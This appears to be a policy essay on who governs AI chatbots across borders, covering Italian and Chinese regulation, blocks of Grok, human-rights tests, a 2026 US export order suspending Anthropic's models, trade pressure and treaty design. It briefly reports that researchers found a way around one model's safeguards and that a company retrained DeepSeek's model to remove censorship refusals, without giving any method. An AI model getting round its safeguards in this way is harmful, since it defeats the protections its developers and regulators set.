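Italy's temporary order led to lasting changes, but its fine has been less successful. In December 2024, after a process lasting more than a year and a half, the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so Italy will collect no money unless a higher court restores it.

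In January 2025, the Garante questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores.

OpenAI and DeepSeek were both based abroad, and the Garante used the same data-protection law against each. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy, while DeepSeek disputed that the law applied to it. Italy still influenced DeepSeek through its competition authority, which investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments to improve the warnings.

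None of this changed the values the models had learned. DeepSeek's model is also open-weight, and an Italian company that ran its own copy would still get the model's built-in refusals.

### China's approval before release

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Their services may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering it.

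A technical standard from February 2024 made these duties specific. It listed 31 risks, some political and others familiar elsewhere, such as discrimination, breach of privacy and theft of trade secrets. A provider had to:

- reject any source of training text if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful
- keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content
- write at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and get it to refuse at least 95% of those sampled
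- write at least 500 more that it should answer, and keep its refusals below 5%

The last requirement stops a company from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses everything. The chatbot is supposed to answer questions about China's political system, provided its answers are acceptable. A similar national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

These rules cover the training text, the fine-tuning and the filters. No other government in this comparison has managed to regulate all three. The rules work because China has its own developers, who need the domestic market and whose staff are under the state's jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China. China has imposed its values mostly on models built there, and has kept out many of those built elsewhere.

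India briefly tried a weaker form of approval. In March 2024, shortly after ministers objected to an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, the government told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models. It dropped the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups and investors protested. A country that depends on foreign models may also find that few developers apply for approval.

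Chinese rules can affect people abroad. A model trained to avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre will also avoid it with users in Nairobi, unless someone retrains it. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025. Its experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company used some 40,000 prompts to train the model to answer questions about them. This is probably the clearest case of one country's values replacing another's in a model, and a private company chose the new values.

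### What developers will adapt, and what they will not

Developers now offer to localise their models for governments. In *Our approach to localization* (2026), OpenAI described a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that takes account of the national curriculum. OpenAI said that a local version could adapt to a country's language, customs and laws, but that some principles in its Model Spec would apply everywhere.

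Those principles forbid using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance, persecution, terrorism, child abuse or weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also rules out using them to manipulate people on a large scale or to exclude people from civic life. Anthropic's constitution has a similar list of "hard constraints", including a ban on helping any group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. No customer, including a government, can switch these constraints off.

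These limits define what a government may do with a model more clearly than what it may keep from its citizens. The Model Spec's limits on localisation have an exception for compliance with the law. If a statute banned discussion of homosexuality, it is unclear whether OpenAI would obey, refuse or leave the country. OpenAI has promised to tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons, and what kind of information is missing. That protection is useful because people who know an answer is incomplete can look elsewhere.

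X's policy on bikini images also sets its limits by local law, which gave people in countries with stricter rules more protection. If the same policy were applied to political speech, people living under censorship would have less freedom.

### When protection becomes censorship

In July 2025, six months before Indonesia blocked Grok, a Turkish court blocked some of the chatbot's posts. Grok had produced vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others, and insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. Both countries applied their own laws to the same American chatbot, in the name of people it had degraded. If sovereignty alone justified Indonesia's order, it would also justify Turkey's.

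Malaysia and Indonesia can also use the powers they used against Grok for other purposes. In 2021, Malaysian prosecutors charged an activist, Heidy Quah, under section 233 over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre. Indonesia's Regulation 5/2020 prohibits content that causes public unrest, which could include a deepfake or a report of police violence. In 2022, the government temporarily blocked PayPal and the games platform Steam under the regulation because they had not registered. In February 2026, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, defended such powers by saying that platforms that take "traffic and profits from Indonesia" must obey its law, according to VOI. Her argument for jurisdiction is sound, but it would justify enforcing a bad law just as well as a good one.

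#### The test in human-rights law

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". It therefore protects people who use a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot itself has a right to speak. A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests.

1. The law must set out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
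2. The restriction must serve a permitted aim: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. It must be necessary for that aim and no broader than the aim requires.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2011 that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and that a state may not ban a site merely for criticising the government. It also said that restrictions to protect morals must draw on the principles of more than one tradition. A rule that forbade chatbots to contradict one religion would have trouble meeting that standard, even if most voters supported it.

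The Grok orders easily satisfy the second test, since the people pictured have a right to privacy and children have a right to protection from sexual exploitation. Britain best satisfies the first test because its statutes define the offences in detail. Indonesia's regulation satisfies it less well because it is broad, even though the images were plainly illegal.

The third test is harder to apply. Blocking all of Grok also stopped people from using it for homework or translation. Disabling only photo editing would have been a narrower remedy, but only X could do that. Malaysia's case is stronger because it asked for safeguards twice before blocking Grok, left the rest of X open and ended the block after 12 days. A permanent block, or one that continued after X had fixed the problem, would be much harder to defend.

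Turkey's order to block Grok's posts fails sooner. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* that the offence of insulting the president was incompatible with freedom of expression because it gives a head of state special protection from criticism. Turkey had not amended the law when its court issued the order in 2025.

The episode also shows that human-rights law is a weak safeguard, because people can use it to identify censorship but not to stop it. Malaysia has never joined the Covenant, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. In many countries, citizens have no independent court where they can challenge a block, and chatbot users may never learn that a filter has removed something.

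#### Does the company have a better claim?

Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reported Musk's complaint that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship". Censorship is a real danger, but that doesn't mean X should decide what Grok may generate. Nobody elected the company, and the people in the photographs had never agreed to its terms. Owen and Hayes cite the Grok images alongside the Tumbler Ridge case as examples of safety decisions that American companies made alone.

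The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) ask companies to respect human rights everywhere, and to honour them as far as they can where national law conflicts with them. The principles give a developer a reason to resist a censor, but they aren't binding and don't give the company authority to write a country's rules. Resistance can also hurt users. When Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, it moved the service to Hong Kong, and people in mainland China were left mostly with search engines that still censored their results.

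The strength of a government's claim depends on how it gained and uses its power. British voters can remove the politicians who wrote the Online Safety Act, and X can challenge Ofcom in court. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who define core socialist values or challenge them in court, so the democratic argument for national rules gives those officials little support. Indonesia and Malaysia hold competitive elections but gave their ministries powers that a less careful minister could easily abuse. They could reduce that risk and keep the speed that worked in January by listing the content that justifies an emergency block, setting an expiry date for each block and requiring a judge to review the order within days.

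## What happens when the developer's home government steps in?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky to release to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair programs and people who attack them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their systems before other developers released anything similar.

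Anthropic chose the organisations itself. The Decoder reports that it picked 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations it did not name. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, the only governments with access until June were the American and British ones. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. When Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, only Germany's said it had begun talks with Anthropic, and it had not yet tested the model. Australian agencies reportedly received a briefing but no access, and could do little more than warn local organisations to strengthen their defences.

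On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that the new countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements and that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure, an electricity company in a country of five million people would rank low, although it might benefit if its software supplier were a partner.

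The European Union had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model because the Commission's power to demand access to models under the AI Act did not begin until August. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials were due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco in late May to learn more about Mythos and ask for access. Anthropic then offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use it securely. They also discussed how much of the EU's systems the American company could see while European bodies used its model.

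### The order of 12 June

Within days of the offer to ENISA, the American government took the decision away from Anthropic. On 9 June, the company had released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts both down | No customers anywhere |
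| 26 June | The government approves a partial release of Mythos 5 | More than 100 American organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order | Unchanged that day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public worldwide for Fable 5, approved American organisations for Mythos 5 |

The dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the number of organisations from The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

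The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that complying required it to disable both models for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Its older models stayed available.

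The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that nobody could enforce such an order on a cloud service. People register with an email address, a VPN can hide their location, and an American could forward the model's answers to a foreigner. With months to prepare rather than one evening, Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports, as banks do.

Allied countries had no more warning than anyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in those countries lost access without any contractual remedy. The order also reportedly cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

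### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a written notice that one company now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department can send the letter confidentially, and the requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. The order was technically a licence requirement, but it worked as a ban as long as the company had no licence. The department had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

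Export law clearly covers a company that ships a controlled machine to another country. It also covers "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. A Brazilian using Fable 5 from São Paulo sends a question to a data centre and gets an answer back, but she does not receive a copy of the model. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the law treats as the exported item.

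| Possible export | Whom a ban would affect | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Mainly foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the parameters |
| Particular answers, such as information needed to build a cyberweapon | Users who obtain those answers | The letter named the models and not any kind of answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export |

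The order needed the broadest reading, which is also the hardest to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count. The department's rules on ordinary software also support a narrower reading. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. Giving a foreigner object code in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

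The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. A foreign developer could copy some of the model's abilities this way without seeing its parameters. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the argument. The Harvard essay replies that if object code does not count as a release just because someone could reconstruct the source code from it, access to a model should not count as one just because someone could distill the model.

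One of the rules the letter cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to a Canadian hospital. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question. Until a court or Congress settles it, foreign users have to assume that the Commerce Department could send another letter.

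### The government's account and Anthropic's

The dispute began with a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. In Sacks's account, as Rozenshtein relays it, the government reluctantly turned to export controls because Anthropic had put keeping its consumer product available ahead of safety.

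Anthropic described the problem as minor. It said other companies' public models could already do everything described in the report, and that nobody had shown it any resulting harm. It argued that if the government recalled every model with this kind of weakness, no developer could release a new one. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received the evidence only verbally.

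Politics may also have played a part. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were still in court when the letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. But hostility to one company does not fully explain that month's events. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The government made that request before a general release, whereas it sent Anthropic an order three days after one.

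The evidence published since then favours Anthropic on the technical point, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company tested several older and weaker models and reported that they could reproduce the findings. It also said that the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Foreign governments had no part in the June decision, so it made little practical difference to them who was right. Either Anthropic's policy had failed to protect the public, as Sacks's position implied, or Washington had cut off hundreds of millions of people over very little.

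### The G7 and the "trusted partners"

Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian-les-Bains in France. Andrea Renda, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American companies could lose value if their government switched access on and off, and said France would invest more in its own AI industry. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight".

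At the opening dinner, delegates discussed an exemption with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomats on a plan to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. One of them said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved companies one at a time, it could admit a French bank but refuse the French agency that supervises the bank's security.

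The summit did not settle the plan. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found the talks inconclusive. The plan does not appear to have led to a published agreement. The Commerce Department lifted its order two weeks after the summit, which removed the most urgent reason for an agreement, but it kept the power to withdraw access again.

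Allies have gained and lost access case by case. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, about three months after Anthropic offered it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay partly to the US government's order and partly to months of argument over the terms. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had released version 5.1, which the agency did not receive.

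Britain then lost the privileged position it had held since April. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official: "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy". Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and said it was working with the government to add international partners.

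Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, said the episode was "just the start of what is to come". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* also quotes him calling a British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph's account that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes. The reversal shows that an ally can regain access, but Britain did so by persuading an administration that could change its mind again.

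The September request also makes the legal argument about exports seem less important than it did in June. Anthropic apparently complied with the request, so the White House did not need to show that testing a model in London was an export. A foreign customer can challenge an order in an American court, as Legion Legaltech did, but it would be much harder to challenge a company's voluntary decision to do what its government asked.

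### Trade pressure on national rules

The American government can also use trade to influence other countries' technology laws. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their supply of American chips.

Such threats work partly because they affect people outside the technology industry. Suppose a country sells $50 billion of goods a year to the United States and wants a chatbot safety rule that would cost American developers $50 million. If the US government responds with an extra 10% tariff, the duty on those goods would be up to $5 billion, a hundred times the cost of the rule. The country's carmakers and farmers would have good reason to lobby their government against the rule.

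Canada passed a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, US President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. The dispute was about money rather than safety, and it did not end Canada's efforts to regulate technology. A year later, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would cover American chatbots.

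In November 2025, South Korea and the United States published a joint fact sheet on a deal in which the United States lowered its tariffs on Korean cars and South Korea promised large investments. South Korea also committed to ensuring that its rules on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. This commitment did not block South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect about ten weeks later.

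American pressure may still have made the law harder to enforce strictly. At first only American models were large enough to trigger the Act's strictest duties, so an American negotiator could call a neutral rule discriminatory in practice. Park lists possible trade disputes among the reasons for the government's caution. Korean employers also wanted lenient enforcement, so it is impossible to say how much of the one-year grace period was due to American pressure.

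The European Union has resisted more openly. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act, the American government imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the law, and on four campaigners. The Commission opened its investigation of Grok the next month anyway. In July 2026, while the EU was still seeking access to Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. That statement covers the text of EU law, but it would be much harder to detect whether trade pressure affected how fast the Commission pursues a case or how large a fine it chooses.

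Trade agreements can also restrict safety testing directly. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prevents each country from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it there. Regulators are exempt when carrying out a specific investigation or inspection. Canada could therefore require the code of a chatbot it was investigating, but probably could not make every developer hand over its code before launch. The agreement has no provision on whether a model's parameters count as source code.

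### Two decisions a host country does not make

A country that relies on a foreign developer's safety policy depends on the company to write a good policy and keep to it. Since the events of 2026, it has also depended on the company's government. ENISA could begin testing Mythos only after Anthropic had agreed to offer it and the US government had agreed to allow it, and either could end the testing.

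A host country can try to influence a company with fines, contracts or the threat of blocking its service, but none of these works well against the American government. A ministry could write a guarantee of continued service into its contract with Anthropic, but the company could not honour it if an export order forbade the service. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days, even from an ally.

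The home government can also undermine a host country's own law. The EU's strongest sanction is to remove a model from its market, which has no effect if the US government has already barred Europeans from using it. A developer could also face contradictory instructions. If the AI Office demanded access to evaluate a model and the White House asked the company to withhold it, the company could not comply with both. There is no public case of this yet. The September request to keep models from British testers was similar, but Britain had no legal right to them.

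American officials have told partners different things about how secure their access to American technology is. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay by consensusdrift, contrasts the White House's offer to help countries build "sovereign" systems on that technology with the Commerce Department's order. It argues that nobody in the administration has explained what assurance partners have that the technology will stay available. The essay accepts that Washington could not promise to supply a country that later became an enemy, so any assurance would have exceptions, and the United States would presumably decide when they applied.

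The American government demands such an assurance for itself. A week before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed a directive on AI and national security requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the government then made Anthropic do this to allied governments. A large customer like the Pentagon can make suppliers accept such terms, but a health ministry in a small country can't, and even the EU had to spend three months negotiating access for one agency.

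Allies do have some influence. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control parts of the chip supply chain, and that American export controls on frontier AI need their cooperation. It adds that more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the June order. Most host countries have neither a role in the chip supply chain nor experts who could influence Washington, so they would need other ways to reduce their dependence.

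### What only a home government can do

The June order also supports a more favourable view of home governments. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by midnight the company had shut down its two best models. No host country has done anything comparable. South Korea has struggled even to get foreign developers to register representatives, and the European Commission has so far used only its power to request information. A home government can reach the developer's offices, staff and computers, so a company that wants to stay in business has to obey.

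That power can improve safety for people abroad. During the 18 days the order lasted, Anthropic trained an additional filter for Fable 5, and American government researchers tested it. The model returned with the filter on 1 July, so people in Kenya and Chile are now protected from some misuse although their governments did nothing. Programmers there also have more harmless requests blocked, according to the company.

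Anthropic also made broader commitments to the American government. It promised to give official testers early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious misuse quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. An executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before release. In October, a new federal task force went further and said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

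Action by the developer's home government may protect a host country better than any law of its own against dangers that cross borders, such as a model that helps people attack widely used software. A home government can act before a model becomes a product, while most host countries can act only once their residents are using it. It can also require the same of every developer in its territory, so that careful developers are not at a competitive disadvantage. This protection does not extend to models built elsewhere, including Chinese open-weight models.

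But a home government uses its power for its own purposes. The June order required Anthropic to block foreigners' access to Fable 5, not to make the model safer for them. When the government relaxed the order on 26 June, it restored access to American organisations first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and their safety institutes weakened the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis. Washington also has little reason to use such powers against harms that matter mainly abroad, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice in Swahili.

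How a government decides matters too. RUSI contrasts the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to a model under a published law, with the American executive order of 2 June, which uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government sees first. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. Foreign governments would have no vote on such a law, but they could read the grounds on which Washington might cut them off and plan accordingly.

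## Are international rules bound to be weaker than national ones?

International rules could give host countries a say in decisions like those that Anthropic and the Commerce Department made without them in June 2026. The usual objection is that such rules will be only as strict as the least willing government accepts. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in environmental treaties, and their work helps show when the objection holds.

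### The least willing country

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal wrote of a "law of the least ambitious program". Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, describe it as the claim that the least enthusiastic party tends to limit what countries can do together.

Suppose five countries prefer different levels of strictness for AI rules, on a scale from 0 to 10. Without a treaty, each sets the level it likes.

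| Agreement | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Minimum of 2, by unanimity | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Same rule of 2 for everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum of 6, by majority vote | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7.2 |

If the treaty needs everyone's consent, country A will not accept a minimum above 2. The others can sign at that level without changing anything, because they already do more. A single rule of 2 for everyone would be much worse, but four of the five countries would refuse it unless they got something in return, such as lower tariffs.

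States can comply fully with a treaty that does not change what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) wrote *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* in response to researchers who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaty promises and concluded that treaties need little enforcement. Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is generally good, but point out that states often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. All five countries in the example would comply perfectly with a minimum of 2. Judging a treaty therefore requires comparing what countries do under it with what they would have done without it.

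Underdal's law also depends on the voting rule. Hovi and Sprinz note that some international bodies decide by majority, which in the example raises the minimum to 6, although country A might then leave or never join. They add that when countries fail to reach a new agreement, an existing one sometimes stays in force. If that treaty already requires 8 and countries can change it only by unanimous consent, the need for consensus protects the strict rule.

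### Floors and ceilings

International rules can set a floor, which is a minimum that countries may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention sets a floor because, under Article 22, nothing in it limits a country's freedom to grant wider protection. A weak floor may do little good, but Chile loses nothing by signing one and then passing a stricter law.

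The same choice arises inside federal countries. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American bills that would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could continue to require more.

Ceilings are more common in trade agreements, such as the North American agreement that bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale. A floor can also become something like a ceiling. In 1995, the UN's food-standards body voted 33 to 29 to adopt limits for growth hormones in beef, although the EU had banned those hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 1998 because it had not supported its stricter rule with an adequate risk assessment.

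Under World Trade Organization rules on technical standards, countries must base their regulations for goods on international standards where these are suitable. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots, because they are mostly services. But a country that helps to write a weak AI standard should make sure the text protects its right to set stricter rules.

### When countries are lax because others are

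In the first example, each country gets the strictness it wants. Now suppose every country wants a strictness of 5 but settles for 2 because it fears losing developers and investment to laxer countries.

Let s be a country's own strictness and m the average strictness of the other four. In invented points, its payoff is:

5s − s²/2 − 3(s − m)

Here 5s − s²/2 is the value of safer AI, which grows more slowly as the rules get tighter, and 3(s − m) is the business a country loses by being stricter than the others. A country that tightens its rules slightly on its own gains 5 − s in safety and loses 3 in business per unit of tightening, so it stops at s = 2. If all five tighten together, none loses business to the others, and they stop at s = 5. Each country's payoff rises from 8 to 12.5.

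The agreement now raises protection everywhere, and even the country with the weakest rules has a reason to sign. The promise is hard to keep, because a country that lowered its protection back to 2 while the others complied would attract their business.

| Agreed strictness | Each country's gain if all comply | Extra gain for one country that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
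| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Moving from 4 to 5 raises the benefit by 0.5 points but the temptation to cheat by 2.5. Countries that cannot check on one another might therefore sensibly settle for 4. Downs and colleagues similarly conclude that the more a treaty demands, the more enforcement it needs.

International rules need not be weaker than national ones. When countries keep their rules lax because they fear one another, a treaty can be stricter than the rules any of them would adopt alone. It adds little when they simply prefer lax rules.

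### Do countries loosen AI rules to compete?

Governments often talk as if they were afraid to regulate AI first. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had just ruled out pursuing comprehensive AI regulation alone. Chatham House attributes the Trump administration's general preference for deregulation partly to fear of losing the American lead over China. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to curb US states' power to regulate AI.

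Other governments have delayed or softened their rules, as the EU did with high-risk systems and South Korea with its fines. But competition with other countries is only one possible reason. Korean employers wanted more time regardless of what other countries did, and Indian start-ups protested against an approval scheme that would have burdened them at home. Fear of American tariffs can also lead governments to adopt lax rules, even when they aren't competing to attract developers.

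Some countries have moved the other way. Canada introduced Bill C-34 a year after Solomon's remark, without waiting for a treaty, and the EU banned "nudification" tools in the same package that delayed its other rules. The evidence that governments worry about competition is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition determines their laws. A better test would track how countries respond when a close rival tightens or loosens its rules, and whether developers actually move or withhold products.

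Most host countries have no frontier developer to lose, so they are more likely to fear that a company will keep its best model out of their market. An international agreement helps with this too, because OpenAI could easily do without customers in one small country but not in fifty.

### Clubs, shared tests and market access

Countries that want stricter rules can form a club and leave the others out. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) predicts pressure on countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, because regulating separately can let companies exploit the laxest rules or split the market into incompatible ones. It also predicts strong resistance, because the stakes are high and interests differ.

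In the example above, a club of three countries would choose a strictness of 3.5, and each member's payoff would rise from 8 to about 9.1. The two outsiders would each get more, about 11.4, because they would keep their strictness at 2 and take some of the members' business. If one of them joined, the club could raise its strictness to 4.25, but the new member's own payoff would fall to about 10.5, so it would stay out unless doing so carried some penalty.

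Robert Trager and colleagues proposed such a cost in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the countries that enforced them. It would inspect governments and leave them to supervise companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that contained, or were made using, AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. In the example, losing market access worth one point would be enough to make the fourth country join.

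Even a careful developer would be shut out if its country were uncertified, which would give it a reason to lobby its government to join. But customs officers would struggle to tell whether a factory had used an uncertified model to design a pump. The threat of exclusion is also much weaker against the United States and China, whose companies have huge home markets. A club would need members with something that American or Chinese developers could not easily replace, such as the EU's consumers or the Dutch machines that print advanced chips.

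Mutual recognition is a milder form of cooperation, in which one regulator accepts another's tests. If Kenya accepted the results of an evaluation by the EU's AI Office, a developer would have to submit its model only once, and Kenya would get expert scrutiny that it could not afford alone. Developers might, however, take their models to the most lenient tester. Shipowners have long registered their ships in countries with weak rules, which is partly why ports now inspect foreign ships themselves. Mutual recognition therefore works best when regulators first agree on minimum standards.

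### What governments have agreed so far

#### The Council of Europe convention

Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention were stricter than the treaty that governments signed. Stoyanova (2025) compares the published versions in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The text originally applied to AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. It also gave people specific rights, including the right to have a human review an AI system's decision. In the July 2023 draft, negotiators removed the direct regulation of companies and many of these rights.

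Under the final text of the Council of Europe's AI convention, each government must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and can change its choice at any time. Under the official explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's own parliamentary assembly regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors.

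This looks like an example of Underdal's law, and campaigners blamed it on the participation of countries such as the United States. But the negotiators' positions are confidential, and Stoyanova thinks any one state's influence is hard to document. She also argues that the treaty's abstract wording does not necessarily make its obligations weak, because courts and governments have to read them together with human-rights law.

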